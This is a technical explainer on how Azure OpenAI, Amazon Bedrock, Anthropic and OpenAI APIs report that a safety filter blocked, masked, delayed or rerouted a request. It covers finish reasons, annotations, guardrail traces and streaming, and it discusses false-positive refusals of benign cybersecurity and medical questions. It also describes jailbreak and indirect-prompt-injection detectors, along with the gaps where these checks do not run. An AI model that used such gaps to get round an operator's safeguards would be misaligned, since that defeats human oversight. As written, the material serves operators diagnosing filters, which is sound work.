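# How Hosted-Model APIs Tell Developers That a Provider's Safety Filter Acted

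## Where a safety filter can act on an API request, and what the response can show

A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers. Other companies build on the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request containing a prompt and settings, and gets back a response. The response is usually in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and their values. One field holds the text that the model wrote. Others hold the model's name, the reason the text ended where it did, and a count of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for).

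Companies that host models also run safety systems around them, which sometimes block, change or delay an answer, or pass the request to a different model. Each of these actions is an *intervention*.

Three parties have a stake in knowing when a filter has acted. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and answers API requests. It may not be the company that trained the model. For example, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure OpenAI, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several developers on Amazon Bedrock. The *operator* is the developer or company that builds a product on the provider's API, and the *end user* is the person who uses that product. The operator cannot read the provider's logs or watch a filter run, so it learns of an intervention almost entirely from the API response, and occasionally from an email. An operator that cannot tell a blocked answer from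 a software fault may keep retrying a request that will fail every time, or spend a day rewriting a prompt that did not cause the failure. The end user knows even less, because the operator chooses what the product displays.

A hypothetical example, with field values taken from the providers' documentation, makes the services easier to compare. A company runs an app that trains security staff, and a trainee asks how a particular malware sample spreads between machines, which defenders need to know. The provider's filter scores the question as a request to build malware, and the provider's systems intervene. This is a *false positive*, a harmless request that a filter treats as harmful. The mistake is plausible, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category of the classifiers around Claude models. OpenAI considers dual-use questions,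 whose answers could serve benign or malicious ends, especially common in biology and cybersecurity.

### The stages of a request

A request can pass through up to five stages, depending on the service. OpenAI drew GPT-5's safety layers in a similar order, from input analysis through behaviour shaping and content filtering to post-processing.

The *input filter* acts first, checking the prompt before generation. It usually relies on a *classifier*, a separate model that scores text for a category of harm and can trigger an intervention. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft runs classifiers for four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and sorts text into four severity levels. It labels text at the lowest level "safe" and does not filter it. Malware is not one of the four categories, so the trainee's question might pass these classifiers but trigger another provider's.

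At this stage the provider can stop the request outright. Operators on Bedrock can attach a *guardrail*, a set of filter policies, to their requests. AWS checks the prompt against all the policies in parallel. If the guardrail intervenes, AWS returns a message configured in advance and discards the model's inference (the run that would have produced the answer). A provider can also use *fallback*, which means answering a declined request with another, usually less capable, model.

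Between the input filter and the model, the provider may add text to the prompt or reword it, so the model answers a different prompt from the one the operator sent. Microsoft lists "prompt transformation" among the default safety policies on Azure OpenAI, alongside content filters and blocklists. Such a change can be a *silent intervention*, one that leaves no mark in the API response.

The model then generates its answer. Providers train models to turn down some requests, so the model can refuse or soften its answer without any filter acting. Such a response is a *trained refusal*. OpenAI used to train its production models either to comply fully or to refuse, and found that this worked well for obviously harmful prompts but badly for dual-use ones. For GPT-5 it adopted "safe completions", a method based on the safety of the answer rather than a choice between complying and refusing. This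 probably makes trained refusals harder to spot from outside, because the trainee may now get a real answer with the technical detail left out. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model as "standard text responses", so on that API they look like any other answer.

An *output filter* runs the same kind of check on the text the model produces. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that if a prompt passes the first check, Bedrock then checks the model's response. The provider can then withhold the response, cut it off partway or replace parts of it.

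Monitoring continues after the reply and affects later requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk threshold. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may take a milder step after a run of risky-looking requests and temporarily check every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Microsoft emails Azure customers once it has confirmed abuse, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend access if they do not.

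This is awkward for the training app, whose users routinely ask about malware. OpenAI recommends that operators send a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual end user, with each request. OpenAI can then block one user without blocking the operator's other users.

### The kinds of signal

The bluntest signal is an HTTP error. Every web response carries a status code: 200 for success, a number in the 400s for a problem with the request, one in the 500s for a problem on the server. When a prompt fails the input filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft returns a 400 with a message:

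```
400 Bad Request
The response was filtered due to the prompt triggering Azure OpenAI's content management policy...
```

Many interventions arrive inside a successful response instead, where the *finish reason* is the field to read. It gives the reason why generation ended, such as a natural end, a length limit or a filter. Depending on the service its name is `finish_reason`, `finishReason`, `stopReason` or `stop_reason`. When an output filter on Azure OpenAI stops an answer, the response contains these lines:

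```
"index": 0,
"finish_reason": "content_filter"
```

Anthropic distinguishes stop reasons, which appear in successful responses, from errors, which indicate failed requests. A refusal has status 200, so Anthropic warns that monitoring only error rates will not detect refusals. Refused requests in a batch job also count as successes.

An *annotation* reports a filter's finding, whether or not the filter blocked anything. Azure OpenAI attaches one result per category:

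```
"hate": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"},
"self_harm": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}
```

According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, operators can turn on annotations even for filters whose blocking they have turned off. An operator can therefore see what a filter would block before turning blocking on.

Bedrock offers more detail in its *guardrail trace*, an itemised record of which guardrail rules matched and what the guardrail did about each. The operator has to switch tracing on. The sample in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* comes from a music app whose operator has banned one genre:

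```
"topicPolicy": {"topics": [
  {"name": "Heavy metal", "type": "DENY", "action": "BLOCKED"}]}
```

*Refusal metadata* mark a response as a refusal and may add a category and an explanation. For the trainee's malware question, a refusal from Anthropic would include:

```
"stop_reason": "refusal",
"stop_details": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber", ...}
```

The last kind of signal is the name of the model that answered, which matters after a fallback. In one of Anthropic's samples the operator asks for one model and a second one replies:

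```
request:   "model": "claude-fable-5"
response:  "model": "claude-opus-4-8"
```

The stop reason in that response is `end_turn`, the value for any answer that finished normally. Software that checks only the stop reason will miss the change of model.

### Streaming

By default, OpenAI generates the whole answer and sends it in a single response. With *streaming*, the provider sends the text in pieces while the model is still generating it. OpenAI's sample stream delivers a joke as "Why", then " don't", then " scientists", each in its own message. Chat products tend to use streaming so that users can start reading sooner.

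Filtering is harder when a response is sent in pieces, because the filter has to judge unfinished text. OpenAI cautions that partial answers may be more difficult to evaluate. A passage on how malware spreads can look different once the next paragraph explains how to detect it. The provider can hold each piece until a filter has checked it, or send it immediately and check it afterwards.

Bedrock and Azure OpenAI both let developers choose whether streamed text is held for scanning or sent immediately. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default synchronous mode, which buffers and scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once the scan finds a problem. The asynchronous mode does not support masking of sensitive information, presumably because the text has already been sent. Microsoft's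 *Content streaming* describes two similar modes for Azure. In the asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees that the filter's signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the response begins to stream. An annotation then rates characters 65 to 1,056 "safe" in all four harm categories. The next message covers the same characters, flags protected material and ends the stream with `content_filter`. The first annotation was accurate for the harm categories, but the protected-material filter had not yet returned a result. When the stream ends, the lyrics could already be on the end user's screen, and Microsoft advises operators to build their own means of removing such text.

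When an API streams a response, it sends the status code before an output filter has seen the full answer, so a 200 does not mean that the request succeeded. Anthropic notes that an error can follow a 200 in a stream, outside the usual error handling. On its API, the stop reason is null in the opening event and gets its value in a later one. OpenAI may send its `cyber_policy` error, which marks a suspicious cybersecurity request, in the middle of other stream events. If an operator requests moderation scores with the answer, OpenAI supplies them only after the full output is available. An app that reads only the text pieces will show the trainee half an answer and record no reason for it if a filter cuts the stream short.

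### Five questions for every service

The same questions apply to each provider's API, and the answers differ:

1. Did something intervene?
2. At which stage?
3. Under which rule?
4. What happened to the content?
5. Was the setting the provider's or the operator's?

An operator can usually tell when a filter has blocked a prompt. Delays are harder to interpret, because an extra check can slow a response that then arrives intact, and this may look to the operator like a busy server. A product may show a notice of such a check, but OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* states that the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

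The operator can sometimes infer the stage from the form of the signal. On Azure OpenAI, a 400 indicates that the filter acted on the prompt, and a 200 with `content_filter` indicates that it acted on the answer. A Bedrock trace has separate entries for input and output. It is often harder to establish which rule the filter applied. Anthropic names a category for many refusals, but when a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation are both null and stay null. Even a named category is much coarser than a rule. From "cyber", the training company would learn which subject caused the refusal, but not which words in the question did.

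AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three outcomes: block the text, mask parts of it with tags such as {NAME}, or take no action and report the finding in the trace. AWS gives masking and blocking the same stop reason, so an operator without the trace cannot use that field to tell a usable masked answer from a preset apology.

Who can fix a false positive depends on who controls the filter. A Bedrock guardrail may be one that the operator wrote, and AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* provides for details of the applied guardrail's origin and ownership. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a library of guardrails that OpenAI publishes and operators run in their own software. Anthropic marks its streaming refusals "Always on". An operator whose own rule blocked a request can edit the rule right away. If Anthropic's classifier blocked it, the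 operator can rephrase the request or retry it on another model, but cannot switch the classifier off.

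## Azure OpenAI: severity annotations and the content_filter result

Azure OpenAI can return a severity score for each category of harm even when an answer passes every filter. It gives developers much less information when the filter itself fails. It also gives less in the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface for multi-step work with tools, where developers have received only the reason `content_filter`.

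### What the classifiers look for

Azure's four harm classifiers rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity. The rating depends on both the subject and how the text treats it. For violence, Microsoft rates the technical specifications of guns as safe, violent scenes in fiction as low, instructions for attacking a person or infrastructure as medium, and terrorist propaganda as high. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers on eight languages, and quality may vary in others.

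According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default threshold is medium for all four categories, on both prompts and answers, so Azure blocks medium and high severity and lets low severity through. Operators can make the filter stricter, to block low severity too, or looser, to block only high, and can choose different settings for prompts and answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering* adds that an operator needs approval to turn these filters off or to make them annotate without blocking.

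A table in the documentation for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on hosted models, labels the "Low" threshold least restrictive and "High" most restrictive, but its definitions imply the opposite. "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, while "High" flags only the worst content. An operator trying to reduce false positives should follow the definitions and choose "High".

Azure also offers optional detectors, which give a yes or no instead of a severity. The field names below come from Microsoft's API reference.

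| Field | What the detector looks for | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| `jailbreak` | Prompts written to make the model break its rules | None |
| `indirect_attack` | Instructions hidden in documents the model reads | None |
| `protected_material_text` | Known text such as lyrics, articles and recipes | None |
| `protected_material_code` | Code that matches public repositories | Link to a matching repository, and its licence |
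| `personally_identifiable_information` | Details that identify a person | A copy of the text with those details masked |
| `ungrounded_material` | Claims that the supplied source documents do not support | Position of the unsupported text |

Each optional detector can run in *annotate mode*, which reports a match but lets the text through, or in *filter mode*, which also blocks the text. A match sets `detected` to true in either mode, and sets `filtered` to false in annotate mode or true in filter mode.

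Filter mode can give the operator less to work with. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* shows the same detector, groundedness, in each mode:

```
annotate:  "detected": true, "filtered": false,
           "details": [{"completion_start_offset": 27,
                        "completion_end_offset": 127}]
filter:    "detected": true, "filtered": true
```

In annotate mode, the operator learns that the unsupported claim lies between characters 27 and 127. The filter-mode sample doesn't include character positions, so an operator who wants to find and correct the claim needs annotate mode.

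In a chat, Microsoft applies the four harm classifiers and the prompt-attack detector only to the latest user message, so a "safe" annotation on the prompt does not cover the earlier conversation. The checks for indirect attacks and groundedness work only on text that the operator has marked as a document with special tags. If an operator pastes a web page into a prompt without those tags, Microsoft does not check it for hidden instructions.

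### A blocked prompt

The HTTP 400 error for a blocked prompt has the code `content_filter`. The useful detail is one level down, in a field named `innererror`. Shortened and reordered, Microsoft's example looks like this:

```
"error": {"code": "content_filter", "status": 400,
  "innererror": {"code": "ResponsibleAIPolicyViolation",
    "content_filter_result": {
      "sexual":    {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"},
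      "hate":      {"filtered": true,  "severity": "high"},
      "violence":  {"filtered": true,  "severity": "medium"},
      "self-harm": {"filtered": true,  "severity": "high"}}}}
```

Three categories caused this block. Software that logs only the outer error code loses that information.

The shorter example in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* has no `innererror`, but a developer who posted on Microsoft's community forum received one. The developer had found that the classifiers missed a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting and had added the term to a custom blocklist. Azure then blocked a prompt containing it. All four harm categories came back "safe", so they did not explain the block. The reason was in a separate entry, `custom_blocklists`, which had `filtered` set to true and gave the name of the developer's list.

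### A blocked answer

When the output filter blocks a non-streamed answer, Azure usually returns no text, only the finish reason `content_filter`. Microsoft notes that Azure occasionally returns part of a longer answer.

An operator can ask for several alternative answers to one prompt. Each has its own finish reason, so one can fail while the others pass:

```
"choices": [
  {"index": 0, "text": "returned text 1", "finish_reason": "length"},
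  {"index": 1, "text": "returned text 2", "finish_reason": "content_filter"}]
```

The blocked answer in this sample contains text, so an app cannot rely on empty answers to detect blocks. It has to read the finish reason of every answer.

Microsoft charges for evaluating a prompt even when the filter blocks it. When the filter stops a streamed answer, Microsoft charges for the prompt and the output generated before the stop.

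### An answer that passes

A passed answer has two sets of annotations. `prompt_filter_results` covers the prompt, and `content_filter_results`, inside each answer, covers the model's text. Microsoft's sample, shortened, shows why both are worth reading even when nothing went wrong:

```
"choices": [{"finish_reason": "stop",
  "content_filter_results": {
    "violence": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"},
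    "protected_material_code": {"detected": true, "filtered": false,
      "citation": {"URL": "...", "license": "EXAMPLE-LICENSE"}}}}],
"prompt_filter_results": [{"prompt_index": 0,
  "content_filter_results": {
    "jailbreak": {"detected": false, "filtered": false}}}]
```

The finish reason is the usual `stop`, even though the model's code matches code in a public repository. Microsoft recommends that the app display the citation with the code. An operator who ignores the code's licence may lose Microsoft's copyright coverage.

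Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an answer that passes the filter has these fields. According to the overview, such a response contains no moderation details, but the sample there uses an old model, `davinci`, and has a timestamp from May 2022. According to the newer Foundry page, every response includes annotations in API version 2024-02-01 and in preview versions from 2023-06-01 onwards. The newer page is probably right, since the forum developer received a full set of annotations in January 2025 for a prompt that had passed, and one of Microsoft's streaming samples includes them for an answer that passed.

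### When the filter itself fails

If the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the model's answer unfiltered. Microsoft confirms this in its current overview. The status is 200 and the finish reason looks normal, so the only warning is an error object among the annotations:

```
"finish_reason": "length",
"content_filter_results": {"error": {
  "code": "content_filter_error",
  "message": "The contents are not filtered"}}
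```

Microsoft advises operators to check for this object on every response. The forum developer's case suggests that the check is easy to get wrong. The blocklist worked on prompts but never on answers, and the response on Microsoft's forum shows the cause:

```
"content_filter_result":  {"error": {"code": "content_filter_error", ...}},
"content_filter_results": {},
"finish_reason": "stop"
```

The error appears in `content_filter_result`, singular. The current documentation places it in the plural field, `content_filter_results`, which is present but empty. Software written from that documentation would therefore find no error and treat the answer as checked.

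Other names vary too. The older error sample has `self-harm` where other samples have `self_harm`, and one streaming sample has `prompt_annotations` in place of `prompt_filter_results`. Microsoft's API reference defines the error code as an integer, but `content_filter_error` is text, so a client that strictly enforces the reference might reject the response containing the warning. Clients are safer accepting both names for each field and treating missing or empty results as unfiltered.

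Returning unfiltered text during a filter outage keeps an app running, which many operators will want. But an operator with a strict duty to filter, such as one with a product for children, has to hold back each answer until it has confirmed from the annotations that the filter ran.

### Streaming and late blocks

In Azure's asynchronous mode, which sends text before the filter has checked it, the stream opens with the annotations for the prompt. Messages containing words then arrive without annotations, mixed with messages that contain annotations but no words. Each of the latter identifies its text by character position, as in this sample from Microsoft:

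```
"content_filter_offsets": {
  "check_offset": 44, "start_offset": 44, "end_offset": 198}
```

Each annotation covers the text from `start_offset` to `end_offset`. `check_offset` is the position up to which Azure has finished all its checks, and it never decreases. Several annotations can cover the same text, so a single "safe" rating does not mean the text has passed every check.

In Microsoft's "Hey Jude" sample, a "safe" annotation preceded a copyright block. The annotation covered characters 65 to 1,056, but its `check_offset` was still 65, so Azure had not finished checking any of that text. An app could have used `check_offset` to detect that a block was still possible.

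Azure counts the positions from the start of the prompt rather than the start of the answer. Subtracting the length of the user's question still leaves a gap of about 30 characters in both samples, presumably because Azure also counts some formatting around the message. In one sample, the question "What is color?" is 14 characters long, but the first annotation of the answer starts at 44. Treating the first `start_offset` as the beginning of the answer may work better, though Microsoft describes the offsets as coarse.

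Annotations can also arrive after the finish reason. In the "What is color?" sample, one covering text up to character 571 follows `stop`. An app needs to keep reading until the stream closes, or it would miss any block on the last part of the answer.

After a late block, the app should delete the text from both the screen and the saved conversation, or the next request will send it back to the model. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Text that the filter flags late as protected material may fall outside Microsoft's copyright coverage.

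### API versions and the newer formats

The annotations an operator receives depend partly on the API version in the request. Microsoft recommends version 2024-02-01 for production use, but tells operators who want personal-data or groundedness detection to use 2025-01-01-preview or later. Indirect-attack detection requires 2024-04-01-preview or later. An operator who followed the production advice could therefore turn on one of these detectors and see no result from it. The newer v1 API does not require a dated version, and Microsoft's reference for it includes fields for all three detectors.

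In Foundry, Microsoft now calls a content filter configuration a *guardrail*. A guardrail is a set of controls, each of which specifies a risk, one or more points at which to check for it, and an action to take. For a plain model, Azure can check the user's input and the final output. For agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks in steps using tools such as search, Azure can also check what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. These two additional checks are in preview.

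Agents have fewer reporting options, however. Every control on an agent must block as well as annotate, so an operator cannot run one in annotate-only mode to see what it would catch. An agent's own guardrail also completely replaces the guardrail of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's input and the final output but has no controls for tools, so Azure does not scan tool traffic for violence. An operator who sees no finding therefore needs to know whether Azure ran the check.

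For ordinary model requests, Microsoft lets operators name a guardrail in the `x-policy-id` request header, which overrides the deployment's guardrail for that call. After a suspected false positive, an operator can send the same prompt under two guardrails and compare the results. Each point where a guardrail checks text adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of latency.

The Responses API has its own filter record. Microsoft's reference gives it four required parts:

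```
blocked                  true or false
source_type              the kind of message checked
content_filter_offsets   the span of text
content_filter_results   the result for each category
```

The category results include a newer detector, `task_adherence`, which checks for agent actions that do not match the user's instructions. As documented, the new format gives a better record than the older one because it puts the block, the source of the text and the category together. Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that this record is sometimes missing when they need it.

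### Blocks with no stated cause

One such report concerns o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model that carries out long research tasks. Muru S (2026), in *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, described connecting the model to a company's internal files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. After the model had searched and fetched documents for some time, some runs stopped with the status "incomplete" and the reason `content_filter`. One file that triggered this contained only a few company names. In a matching post on Microsoft's community forum, the developer added that the same file and research topic sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Neither post includes any indication of which text triggered the filter.

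Karnam Venkata Rajeswari, a Microsoft moderator, told Muru S on 25 March 2026 that the filter checks the prompt, the final answer, the model's internal reasoning, the search queries it writes, and the text its tools return. A match in any of these ends the whole task. Azure then discards the partial reasoning, and nobody can identify the trigger afterwards. This would explain why clean files did not help, since the offending text could be a query that the model wrote and no person saw. It would also fit the intermittent failures, because a model's reasoning differs from run to run.

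Another participant in the thread suggested that the response's `incomplete_details` field would show where the filter acted. The moderator's account makes that unlikely, and the developer reported only the reason `content_filter` from that field. The moderator recommended adding a line of context to sparse files, returning longer passages from the search tool, and adjusting the filter's sensitivity. These steps seem sensible, but the moderator gave no figures for how well they work.

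The problem also affects simple questions. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) reports asking GPT-5.2 what a particular company does and getting a stock apology. The reason was again `content_filter`, but `content_filters`, the field for the filter record, was null. LaBossiere had already switched the protected-text detector to annotate mode after seeing it block such questions.

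A volunteer moderator, who does not work for Microsoft, blamed a second layer of filtering that customers cannot configure. Microsoft's documentation of its guardrails describes no such layer, so this is best treated as a guess. The moderator also raised a simpler possibility, that LaBossiere had created the new policy without assigning it to the deployment. That might explain the block, but it would not explain why the field was null.

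An apology in the response text is poor evidence that a filter acted. Mujtaba (2026) reported a nearly identical apology in reply to harmless requests about medical appointments, with the violence and self-harm filters set to block only high-severity content. A filter could have caused that response, or the model could have written the refusal itself. If the finish reason is ordinary and nothing is flagged in the annotations, the model more likely refused because of its training.

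### The malware question on Azure

The security trainee's question about how malware spreads would probably pass Azure's harm classifiers. The violence classifier might flag the question if it were about an attack on a power station, because instructions for violent acts against infrastructure count as medium severity.

The prompt-attack detector is a likelier source of trouble. One of the behaviours that Microsoft classes as a prompt attack is asking the model for encoded output. Malware often hides its commands by encoding them, so a trainee might well ask to see an encoded example. If the detector is in filter mode and makes this mistake, the hypothetical response would include:

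```
"code": "content_filter", "status": 400,
"innererror": {"content_filter_result": {
  "jailbreak": {"detected": true,  "filtered": true},
  "violence":  {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}}}
```

The operator could answer the five questions as follows, provided that its client library passes on the whole error:

1. **Did something intervene?** Yes. The code `content_filter` separates this from other 400 errors.
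2. **At which stage?** On the prompt, before the model answered.
3. **Under which rule?** The prompt-attack detector. The response does not identify the words that triggered it.
4. **What happened to the content?** Azure rejected the whole request, so the trainee gets no answer.
5. **Whose setting was it?** The response does not name the guardrail, so the operator has to look up which one applied.

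For other blocks, the response sometimes contains a clue to the fifth question. A blocklist's name suggests that the operator wrote the rule. The default threshold does not block low-severity text, so if such text is blocked, someone must have made the filter stricter.

Because the prompt-attack detector is optional, the training company could let the question through by switching the detector to annotate mode. The trainee might still get a vague answer if the model itself leaves out the technical detail. Azure would report that answer with an ordinary finish reason and "safe" in every category, as it would a complete answer. These fields also don't cover Azure's separate abuse monitoring.

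## Amazon Bedrock: guardrail traces, and whose filter they describe

On Amazon Bedrock, the operator normally configures the filter, called a guardrail, whereas Azure OpenAI comes with harm filters already set. The guardrail trace describes what that guardrail did. AWS and the companies whose models it hosts also have their own safety systems. When one of those intervenes, the operator has to look elsewhere in the response and often finds much less information.

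### What a guardrail contains

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards that an operator can combine in one guardrail. Each has its own entry in the trace:

| Safeguard | What it looks for | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | `contentPolicy` |
| Denied topics | Subjects that the operator has described and banned | `topicPolicy` |
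| Word filters | Exact words or phrases, and a ready-made profanity list | `wordPolicy` |
| Sensitive information filters | Personal data, and text patterns that the operator defines | `sensitiveInformationPolicy` |
| Contextual grounding checks | Answers that the source documents do not support, or that miss the question | `contextualGroundingPolicy` |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Answers that conflict with a set of logical rules | `automatedReasoningPolicy` |

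The operator attaches a guardrail to a request by giving its ID and version. A version is a fixed snapshot of the guardrail. AWS's *Test your guardrail* notes that later changes don't affect an app until it uses the new version. An operator who fixes a false positive in the working draft therefore also has to update the app.

For content filters, the operator chooses a strength, and the filter gives each match a confidence level. AWS explains that at HIGH strength, the guardrail blocks even matches with LOW confidence. On Azure, by contrast, the "High" threshold lets the most text through. An operator moving a product from one service to the other could easily choose the opposite of the setting they intended.

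With the Converse API, Bedrock's common chat format for models from different developers, guardrails do not check tool definitions, the arguments that the model writes for a tool, or the results that the app sends back. Guardrails also skip the model's reasoning. They check the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) only if the operator wraps it in a `guardContent` block. If the operator wraps any part of the messages, the guardrail checks only the wrapped parts, although AWS says a word filter may still check the rest.

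The trace includes a count of how much text the guardrail covered:

```
"guardrailCoverage": {"textCharacters": {"guarded": 39, "total": 72}}
```

The numbers in this sample match the music app's request. The question about heavy metal songs is 39 characters long, and the other 33 are an unwrapped instruction to answer only with a list. If "guarded" is much lower than "total", a clean trace is weak evidence about the request as a whole.

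### A blocked request in Converse

When a guardrail blocks text, the stop reason is `guardrail_intervened`, and the operator's preset message takes the place of the answer:

```
"stopReason": "guardrail_intervened",
"usage": {"inputTokens": 0, "outputTokens": 0, "totalTokens": 0},
"content": [{"text": "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music."}]
```

If the operator has turned tracing on, the response also has a `trace` field. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* gives the guardrail's part of it four fields:

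- `inputAssessment`: the findings on the prompt
- `outputAssessments`: the findings on the model's answer
- `modelOutput`: the text that the model wrote
- `actionReason`: a short reason for the action

Both assessment fields group their findings by guardrail ID, which identifies the source of each finding when more than one guardrail applies. In a stream, the stop reason arrives in the `messageStop` event and the trace in the `metadata` event, so software that stops reading at the stop reason may miss the trace.

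AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* lists three trace settings, `disabled`, `enabled` and `enabled_full`, but does not define them. With `enabled`, the samples contain only the rules that matched. `enabled_full` probably adds the rules that were checked but did not match. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* describes such an option, `FULL`, for a related API and recommends it for debugging. `FULL` does not cover word filters or the operator's own text patterns.

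Even the `enabled` setting provides some evidence that a check took place, because each assessment records how many units of text each safeguard processed. If `contentPolicyUnits` is 1 and there is no match, the content filter ran and found nothing.

With tracing off, the operator still learns that a guardrail intervened, but not which rule matched, the filter's confidence or how much text the guardrail covered. The operator can still tell whether the prompt or the answer was blocked by writing a different preset message for each, as in AWS's music example. Token counts may also help, since they are all zero in the blocked-prompt sample and a blocked answer would presumably have used some tokens.

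### Masked answers

Because a masked answer has the same stop reason as a blocked one, the operator has to look in the trace to tell them apart. This is AWS's sample of a masked answer, shortened and reordered:

```
"stopReason": "guardrail_intervened",
"content": [{"text": "My name is {NAME} and my email is {EMAIL}. ..."}],
"trace": {"guardrail": {
  "actionReason": "No action.\nGuardrail masked.",
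  "outputAssessments": {"3o06191495ze": [{
    "sensitiveInformationPolicy": {"piiEntities": [
      {"type": "NAME", "match": "Alice Henderson", "action": "ANONYMIZED"}, ...]}}]}}}
```

For a block, `action` would be `BLOCKED`. Testing `action` is safer than testing `actionReason`, which here begins with "No action" even though the guardrail changed the text.

The sample also shows that a trace can expose personal data. The `match` field contains the real name that the guardrail removed, and `modelOutput` contains the whole answer before masking. An operator who masks personal data to keep it out of the app's logs would put it back by logging the trace. AWS advises operators to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it separate from ordinary responses.

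An app with tracing off could compare the answer with its own two preset messages. If the stop reason is `guardrail_intervened` and the text matches neither message, the guardrail probably masked something. Looking for tags such as {NAME} is less reliable, because a model asked for a letter template might write them too. Treating every `guardrail_intervened` response as a failure would throw away usable answers.

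### Detect mode

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced detect mode, the report-only option, for previewing a guardrail's results before deploying it. The same release let operators apply a policy to prompts, answers, or both.

A detect-mode match leaves no sign outside the trace. たかくに (2025), in *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, put a content filter in detect mode and sent a short prompt that the filter scored as an insult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied with a list of angry songs. The response, shortened, contained:

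```
"stopReason": "end_turn",
"trace": {"guardrail": {"inputAssessment": {"mcfckqgoekhi": {
  "contentPolicy": {"filters": [{"type": "INSULTS", "confidence": "HIGH",
    "filterStrength": "HIGH", "action": "NONE"}]}}}}}
```

The match was high-confidence, so the filter would have stopped the prompt in blocking mode. たかくに was using AWS's sample program, which prints the trace only when the stop reason is `guardrail_intervened`. The match appeared on screen only because たかくに had added a line to print the whole response. An operator testing a guardrail in detect mode needs to save the trace from every response, including those that look normal.

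`NONE` could also become ambiguous under `enabled_full`, because rules that found nothing may have the same action. A separate field, `detected`, would show whether a rule found anything. AWS's detect-mode sample includes `"detected": true`, but AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists the field as optional, and it was missing from たかくに's response.

### InvokeModel and ApplyGuardrail

Converse is one of several ways to use a guardrail. InvokeModel uses each model's own request and response formats, and AWS adds the guardrail's fields to the response. ApplyGuardrail checks text without running a model.

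| | Converse | InvokeModel | ApplyGuardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of an intervention | `stopReason`: `guardrail_intervened` | `amazon-bedrock-guardrailAction`: `INTERVENED` | `action`: `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` |
| Findings on the prompt | `inputAssessment` | `input` | `assessments`, when the request gives `INPUT` as the source |
| Findings on the answer | `outputAssessments` | `outputs` | `assessments`, when the request gives `OUTPUT` as the source |
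| Tracing needed for findings | Yes | Yes | No |

Whenever a guardrail is on, AWS includes the action field in the InvokeModel response, with the value `NONE` if the guardrail did not intervene, so the operator can confirm that a guardrail was attached even with tracing off. In Converse, the operator can't tell from an ordinary stop reason whether the guardrail passed the text or the request had no guardrail. When InvokeModel streams its answer, the trace comes only with the last chunk.

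When a block leaves no trace, an operator who kept the prompt can use ApplyGuardrail to run it through the same version of the guardrail and see which rule matched. A newer API, InvokeGuardrailChecks, returns more detailed results. Sample output published by Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, includes severity scores for violence, misconduct and other categories, and separates prompt attacks into jailbreaks, injected instructions and attempts to extract the system prompt.

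### Guardrails that another team imposed

Large companies often have a separate AWS account for each team or product. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a company can now impose a guardrail on all these accounts from its central management account. A team that attached no guardrail, or a lenient one, can then receive `guardrail_intervened` because of a rule it has never seen.

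Up to three guardrails can apply to one request: the organisation's, the account's and the one named in the request. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that Bedrock enforces all of them and applies the most restrictive setting. Loosening the team's own guardrail therefore does not lift a block imposed by the account's or organisation's guardrail.

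The trace can identify the source of a guardrail in `appliedGuardrailDetails`. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* defines these fields:

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| `guardrailOrigin` | `REQUEST`, `ACCOUNT_ENFORCED` or `ORGANIZATION_ENFORCED` |
| `guardrailOwnership` | `SELF`, or `CROSS_ACCOUNT` if another account owns the guardrail |
| `guardrailId`, `guardrailVersion` | The guardrail and version that Bedrock applied |
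| `guardrailArn` | The guardrail's full AWS address |

The address contains a 12-digit account number, which the team can use to find out whom to ask for a change. But all these fields are optional, and the samples in AWS's Converse guide do not include them. A team without its own guardrail can probably still request the trace, since the guardrail ID is optional in the request's settings.

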